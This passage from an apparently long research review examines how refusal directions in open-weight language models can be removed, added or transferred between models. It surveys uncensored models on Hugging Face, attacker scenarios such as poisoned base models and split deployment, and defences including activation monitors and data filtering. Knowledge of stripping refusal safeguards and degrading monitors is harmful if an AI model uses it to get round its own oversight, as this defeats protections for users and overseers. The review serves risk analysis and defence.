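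Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared two kinds of refusal with tighter controls, using 213 sets of four similar prompts. In one set, a prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another might ask for a real private individual's number. Each was matched with a prompt that the model should answer. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models, both as released and after further training in the two kinds of refusal.

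The knowledge and safety directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A classifier trained on safety refusals also classified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58–63% on safety refusals (chance is 50%). The classifiers must therefore also depend on features specific to one kind of refusal.

The signals that distinguished refusals due to ignorance from refusals due to a rule became strong only in the final layers. Son and colleagues suggest that the decision to refuse forms first and the reason for it forms later. In their steering tests, adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the prompts they would otherwise have answered, with the largest effect in Llama and the smallest in Gemma.

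### When removal increases refusal

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) presents the sharpest apparent conflict with the single-direction claim. The study tested five models on the same harmful requests with and without software tools. Depending on the model, 10–52% of the requests it had refused in conversation led to an unsafe action when tools were available.

They also computed a refusal direction in each model from ordinary conversation. The table shows the effects of removing it and of adding it at one and two times the average gap between harmful and harmless requests along that direction. "Unusable" means that at least a quarter of the answers were repetitive or meaningless.

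| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after removal | Harmless requests refused, one gap added | Harmless requests refused, two gaps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | 68% → 33% | Unusable | Unusable |
| Mistral 7B | 49% → 33% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% → 59% | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78% → 94% | 33% | Unusable |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% → 100% | 1% | Unusable |

Removing the extracted direction lowered refusal in three models and raised it in Qwen and Gemma. The quality of the directions is a more likely cause than a fixed difference between families, because Arditi and colleagues had reduced refusal in earlier Qwen and Gemma models. They accepted a direction only if removing it hardly changed a model's predictions on harmless requests. Only Command R's direction met this standard, and removing it also produced the largest fall in refusal. Removing Qwen's direction changed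 predictions by about 16 times the limit, and removing Gemma's by more than 100 times, so those directions evidently encoded a great deal besides refusal. These two models may still have a single refusal direction that this method did not find.

The refusal direction also depended on the situation within a single model. When Gupta, Saha and colleagues recomputed it from requests with tools available, its cosine similarity with the original was 0.74 to 0.80 in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, but 0.39 in Command R and 0.21 in Llama. Activation along the original direction still helped predict unsafe actions in all five models. Restoring that activation to its level in conversation prevented 13% to 90% of those actions, mostly because the model then used no tool.

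### Strengths do not carry over between models

The gap that Gupta, Saha and colleagues used as their unit was 7 in Mistral and about 18,500 in Gemma, more than 2,600 times as large. Adding 7 to Gemma would therefore cover only 0.04% of its gap, and adding 18,500 to Mistral would far overshoot Mistral's gap.

Other studies found smaller but still large differences between models. To make models refuse nearly everything, Joad and colleagues used a strength of 2.5 in Llama 3 8B, 15 in Qwen 7B and 100 in Gemma 2 9B. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' Llama models, a strength of 10 reduced accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 35.5% to zero, while accuracy in their Gemma models was stable up to a strength of 20.

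Much of this reflects differences in activation length. Nguyen and colleagues correct for these layer by layer because activations also grow with depth. Measuring the intervention's size as a multiple of the gap between activations on harmful and harmless requests also puts it on a common scale.

Models still respond differently to rescaled pushes. With one gap added, Qwen refused 33% of harmless requests and Gemma refused 1%. With one and a half gaps, Qwen refused 53%, while 91% of Gemma's answers were unusable. Gemma thus went from almost no response to breakdown, with no useful effect at any strength tested. Two gaps were tolerable for Llama but ruinous for Qwen. Even after rescaling, the strength used in a source model is therefore a poor guide to whether the same push will be too weak or too strong for an untested receiver.

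### A direction, a concept or only a behaviour?

If two models literally shared a refusal direction, copying it from one to the other would work for both addition and removal. The two Llama 3.1 fine-tunes come close to this, as do the Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 models when the direction is copied from chat model to base model. The Llama base model's refusal direction fails in the instruct model, even though the two models' coordinates are similar enough that a truthfulness direction transfers between them.

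Armstrong and colleagues' maps, fitted to ordinary text, carried a refusal direction between model families better than a random one. There would be no reason to expect this if the models shared only a behaviour. Oozeer and colleagues also report effective transfer with mapped refusal vectors.

A shared concept fits the evidence best, although "refusal" covers more than one concept. A model can recognise that a request is harmful without declining it, and can decline for reasons unrelated to harm. Cao, Lyu and colleagues found that recognition of harm largely survived fine-tuning, while changes in the model's behaviour came with changes in the signal just before the answer. Work on different kinds of refusal suggests that several reasons for refusing lead to a common commitment to decline, which produces a similar response. Each model encodes that commitment along its own direction or directions,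 and closely related models often inherit or develop similar ones.

This makes overshooting most promising for adding refusal directions between close relatives, where the copied direction still points largely the right way.

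## What transfer adds to the risk from open-weight models

Most developers of open-weight chat models train them to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who downloads the weights can undo that training. Many people already do this without using a vector from another model. Transfer makes open-weight models more dangerous only if it makes some harm possible or easier for someone.

### How common modified models are

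Three groups have searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for models with reduced refusal. Lin, Li and colleagues identified 11,598 in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), the newest of which dates from March 2025. Bahrad Sokhansanj counted 8,608 repositories in September 2025 for *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025). The most recent survey, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the AI security company 10a Labs, lists 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026.

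These totals are rough. Lin and colleagues included models that their developers had released with little or no safety training, and seven of those account for about 40% of the downloads in their survey. Sokhansanj's search terms included "role-play", which does not always mean that someone has weakened a model's refusals. 10a Labs sorted its results with a language model and did not check them by hand. Compressed copies also made up three-quarters of Lin and colleagues' models and two-thirds of 10a Labs' repositories.

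Hugging Face listed about 600 models modified by directional ablation in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original modified models a month before a tool automated the process in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

The modifications usually make models comply with harmful requests. Lin and colleagues sampled 12 models for each modification method and gave each model 55 harmful requests. Fine-tuned models answered 78% of the requests, compared with 21% for the original models. Models modified by directional ablation answered 68%, compared with 13% for their originals. In Sokhansanj's tests, 20 modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, while five unmodified models complied with 19%.

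Modified models are still a small part of open-model use. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads of them in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for one popular Qwen model. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 prominent open models between November 2023 and March 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of users, because one person or server can download the same model many times. 10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended a modified model. Its classifier labelled a quarter of these projects explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous.

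Most modified models come from a few families. 10a Labs' percentages imply that Llama and Qwen each account for roughly 30% of the repositories, Gemma for 10% and Mistral for 9%. In Sokhansanj's data, Qwen's share rose from 17% before March 2025 to 32% afterwards.

This concentration may add less to the value of a transferable vector than it seems to, because a family can contain several lineages, and a vector that works throughout one of them would reach only part of the family's share.

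### What a borrowed vector saves an attacker

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts broadly agree on judging openness by its marginal risk, or how much releasing a model raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives. We can judge transfer the same way, by comparing what an attacker could do with transfer and without it.

An attacker who has a model's weights can fine-tune the model, find its own refusal direction or download a copy that someone else has modified, all at little cost. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites a case in which fine-tuning cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1% for less than $200.

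Direct transfer would save this attacker only the step of finding the direction in the receiver. Mapped transfer would not save any work, because fitting the map requires running many texts through both models, which is usually more work than finding the direction.

Borrowed directions also work worst for removing refusal, which is what most of these attackers want. Overshooting cannot make up for this, because plain removal of a direction has no strength setting. When an attack adds a vector instead, an attacker with the weights can try several strengths in the receiver, so there is no reason to overshoot in the source.

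An attacker who can only send text to a closed model cannot use a steering vector on it. But they can develop adversarial text on an open model and try it on the closed one, and Angell and colleagues' results suggest that text that strongly affects the source model is more likely to work on similar models. Open weights create this risk whether or not steering vectors transfer.

Some models have little refusal to remove. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before the company published its weights in July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block offensive cyber operations, so an attacker who wanted that kind of help would gain nothing from a borrowed vector.

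One objection is that convenience matters even when the alternatives are easy. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, notes that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is very different from giving everyone a ready-made model. A vector that worked across a lineage would be very convenient to share. For Llama 3.1 8B it would be about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, whereas the most common repository size in Sokhansanj's survey was 15.8 gigabytes. But the scripts that people use to modify models are also small, and many are already public, so a vector would be only modestly more convenient.

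### Where transfer could give an attacker something new

Transfer could matter more when the attacker cannot work on the final model directly. For example, someone could publish an altered base model, and other developers might build on it without knowing about the change. In Glass and colleagues' experiments, part of a refusal edit's effect usually survived supervised fine-tuning, and nearly all of it survived reinforcement learning. Compression preserves such changes too. The compressed models Lin and colleagues tested answered 68% of harmful requests, compared with 72% for the modified models they came from.

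The documentation might not warn those developers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models and found that 99.6% had a model card, a document describing the model, but only 75.2% had fields specifically about safety. Still, a developer could find out that a model had generally stopped refusing by sending it a few dozen harmful requests. An edit that affected only one subject would be harder to notice, but Glass and colleagues did not test one.

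An attacker can also do this without a steering vector, by training a backdoor into a model and publishing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that open models often pass through many developers, any of whom could introduce harmful behaviour. An activation edit would serve an attacker better only if it lasted longer or was harder to detect than a trained backdoor, and we don't know whether either is true.

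The strongest case for added risk involves a company that runs many fine-tunes of one public base model and lets users alter the models' activations. An attacker could develop a vector on the base model and apply it to a fine-tune whose weights they cannot download. Overshooting could help the attacker if the company limits how often they can test different strengths.

Results from public models suggest that such an attack would be unreliable. When Du, Li and colleagues tried to remove refusal from Llama 3.1's instruct model, a direction taken from the base model barely worked, while one from another fine-tune worked much better. The attacker would therefore do better with a vector from a public fine-tune than with one from the base model. The company could prevent the attack by not letting users alter activations in other customers' models.

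A related case could arise from split deployment, in which a developer keeps some of a model's layers on its own server and lets users run the rest. The user's device and the server exchange activations, so a user could alter them without having all the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss split deployment as a possible step before full release, and they focus on the danger that users could reconstruct the layers on the server. Users could also interfere with the model by using a vector from a related open-weight model.

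| What the attacker has | What they can do without transfer | What a borrowed vector adds |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver's weights | Fine-tune it, find its own direction or download a modified copy | Very little |
| A text interface to a closed model | Search for text that works | Nothing |
| A base model that others will build on | Train in a backdoor | Little, unless edits last longer or are harder to detect |
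| Access to activations, but not to all the weights | Search by trial and error | Possibly a lot |

These ratings are judgements based on the transfer experiments, since nobody appears to have tested the last two cases as attacks. The last case adds the most risk per model, but it depends on a service that few companies have a reason to offer.

### Defences that could cover a whole lineage

Shared coordinates could also help defenders. A company that runs a hundred fine-tunes of one chat model could train a single monitor to detect harmful requests from the model's activations and use it on all of them. Cao, Lyu and colleagues found encouraging evidence that recognition of harm largely survives fine-tuning. On prompts from new sources, however, the models with weakened refusal kept only 0.84 of the separation between harmful and harmless requests.

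Even a modest loss of separation can make a monitor much less useful. Suppose scores for harmful and harmless requests are normally distributed, harmful requests score three standard deviations higher on average, and the company sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless requests trigger an alarm. The table shows how many harmful requests the monitor would catch if the separation shrank and the company reset the threshold to keep false alarms at 1%.

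| Share of separation kept | Distance between averages, in standard deviations | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 75% |
| 0.84 | 2.52 | 58% |
| 0.70 | 2.10 | 41% |

The company would therefore have to test the monitor on every fine-tune, but would not have to train a new one each time. If the scores had all shifted together, it could use harmless requests to reset the threshold.

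Defenders might also be able to use monitors across families. Sadeghi and Becker found that probes generally survive translation better than steering vectors do. That favours defenders who only need to detect harmful requests over attackers who need to change the model's answers.

A protective vector would push a model towards refusing or away from unsafe actions. Bonás and colleagues came closest to showing that such a vector can transfer. They used directions from a smaller model to reduce unsafe tool calls in two larger ones. Adding a copied refusal direction also works well between some closely related models, but at the strengths tested it made them refuse almost every harmless request. A defender could avoid much of this over-refusal by adding the vector only when a monitor detects a harmful request.

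Overshooting would be a poor strategy for the defender. A company that runs the receiving models can test several strengths in each, and a stronger intervention than necessary would make them less useful. Models also differ so much in the strength they can tolerate that one fixed setting could ruin some of the models it was supposed to protect.

Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch off both kinds of defence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls disabling external safeguards trivial. Most people who use models with reduced refusal probably run them locally. In October 2025, Sokhansanj checked a large service that offers models from many hosts and found only one such model among 529. Monitors for a whole lineage would therefore mainly help companies prevent misuse of ordinary fine-tunes on their own servers.

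A company also has to know which lineage a model belongs to. As Casper and colleagues explain, researchers can now compare the weights of two models to test whether they were trained independently, and have reconstructed family trees from weights alone. Each comparison takes little compute, but mapping all of Hugging Face would require millions. Current methods are also less reliable when a model combines several parents, was trained on another model's outputs, or comes from a developer who deliberately hides its origin. Watermarks, which are identifying marks built into a model, can become undetectable after ordinary fine-tuning or compression.

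Glass and colleagues found that fine-tuning leaves activation edits almost intact in the weights, which might help with detecting them. If someone removed a refusal direction from a public model and published the result, a company could compare the suspect weights with the original and look for a direction along which the suspect weights write unusually weakly. This should work even if later training had brought refusal back. It would not detect ordinary fine-tuning, which is also a cheap way to remove refusal, and an attacker who expected the check might be able to disguise the edit.

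### Safeguards that do not depend on refusal

Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests, while filtering its pre-training data can limit its ability to help with them. A steering vector can make the model refuse less often, but it cannot supply facts the model never learned. Filtering should therefore still provide some protection after someone removes refusal, whether or not they used a vector from another model.

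O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text about biological threats. The review by Casper and colleagues, which O'Brien co-wrote, reports that the filtering significantly reduced the model's knowledge of the subject and used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The filtered model withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

The filter also removed many harmless documents. The model could still answer questions about biological threats when it had a textbook or scientific paper to read, so an attacker could make up for some of its missing knowledge by giving it search tools. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they are unsure how hard it would be for an attacker to obtain suitable training data.

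Results also vary by model and subject. OpenAI found that the filtering it tried on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, was ineffective. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering. It does less to prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, and it may be hard to apply to cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

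Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's safeguards difficult to remove. Developers often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial training examples. When other researchers attacked these methods, the best held for only several hundred steps, and standard ones failed within dozens. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

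Most of these tests used fine-tuning as the attack. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant models as adversarially against several other attacks, including attacks on internal activations. We therefore don't know whether tamper-resistant training would stop a borrowed vector. It might stop one by accident if it changed the model's internal coordinates, but the model could still be vulnerable to an attack on its own refusal direction.

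Casper and colleagues also checked what developers say about these safeguards by reading the technical report for the most-downloaded 2025 model or model family from each of ten leading organisations.

| Safeguard | Reports that mention it |
|---|---|
| Filtering or selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 of 10 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 of 10 |
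| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing the model's origin and descendants | 0 of 10 |

A developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it. Only OpenAI's report for gpt-oss included a tampering test. Before releasing the model, OpenAI fine-tuned it adversarially to estimate the worst that others could do with it.

Developers who adopt such tests will not need a separate one for every vector that someone might borrow. They can find the model's own refusal direction and try it at several strengths. In most of the transfer experiments, a borrowed vector did no better than the receiver's own, so this test should roughly show the worst case. The exceptions, such as the French steering vector that worked far better in Gemma 2 9B than the model's own, are a reason to also test a few vectors from closely related models.

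### The case for openness

Open weights also have large benefits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that a provider cannot change or withdraw an open model that people already rely on, and that some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Steering research requires it because researchers have to read and alter a model's activations. Experiments on refusal directions showed how to weaken a safeguard, but they also gave defenders a way to monitor it.

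The other arguments concern cost, privacy and power. The CTC article lists privacy, regulatory compliance and national sovereignty among the reasons organisations choose open models, and stresses that its warnings are not an argument against publishing weights. Although Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* is critical of Chinese models, it acknowledges that American users can inspect open ones and run them entirely on American hardware. This removes some of the risks of sending data to a foreign company.

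Some people also defend models that never refuse. Michigan Public reports that they can help cybersecurity researchers, and that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing refusal, argues that a few companies should not decide what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, they would become more entrenched. His argument is stronger against letting companies restrict political or sexual content than against letting them block help with weapons.

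How much extra harm modified models cause is also uncertain. The CTC article reports a test of the usual objection, that dangerous information is already online. The test compared nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models with what a competent person could find by searching, and about a third of the answers provided real help beyond that. But only two of the 27 models had been deliberately made to refuse less, so much of the problem came from models in their ordinary form. The test also graded only what the models wrote, not what people managed to do with it.

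Arditi, who helped discover refusal directions, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about models with refusal removed.

### Release decisions and rules on modified models

Expert reports generally recommend better safeguards and testing instead of an end to open releases. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said that open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones and that techniques for reducing their risks "remain immature". The 2026 edition concludes that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. It also recommends that developers assess a model's potential for harm before release, according to Michigan Public.

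Casper and colleagues favour a mix of open and closed models. They think that some models could enable serious misuse if released openly, and that keeping others closed could hold back science or concentrate power. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the think tank CFG, also rejects a simple choice between open and closed.

Some developers have begun releasing models in stages. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it released the weights after two weeks of evaluation with those partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as close to the best American models at finding software vulnerabilities.

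The delay gave defenders some time, but it did not protect the model's safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and found that it exploited known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, after Anthropic's researchers had removed its safety restrictions, the model complied with every harmful request. By early October, people had published versions on Hugging Face that refused fewer requests.

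Government rules fit modified models poorly. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Directional ablation uses almost none, so it would fall below this threshold however much it changed the model's behaviour. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order required agencies to set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. As the CTC article points out, a government can have a closed model withdrawn if it proves dangerous, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

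That leaves much of the decision to the sites that host the models. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or write malicious code, but a model that refuses fewer requests does not necessarily break that rule. Stokel-Walker found that the site had removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking but left similar models online.

Removing an original model also does little once others have copied it. 10a Labs found that people had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, and that one producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies. But three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies, so a site could reduce the supply more by acting on those accounts than by pursuing more than a thousand producers. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models are still available elsewhere.
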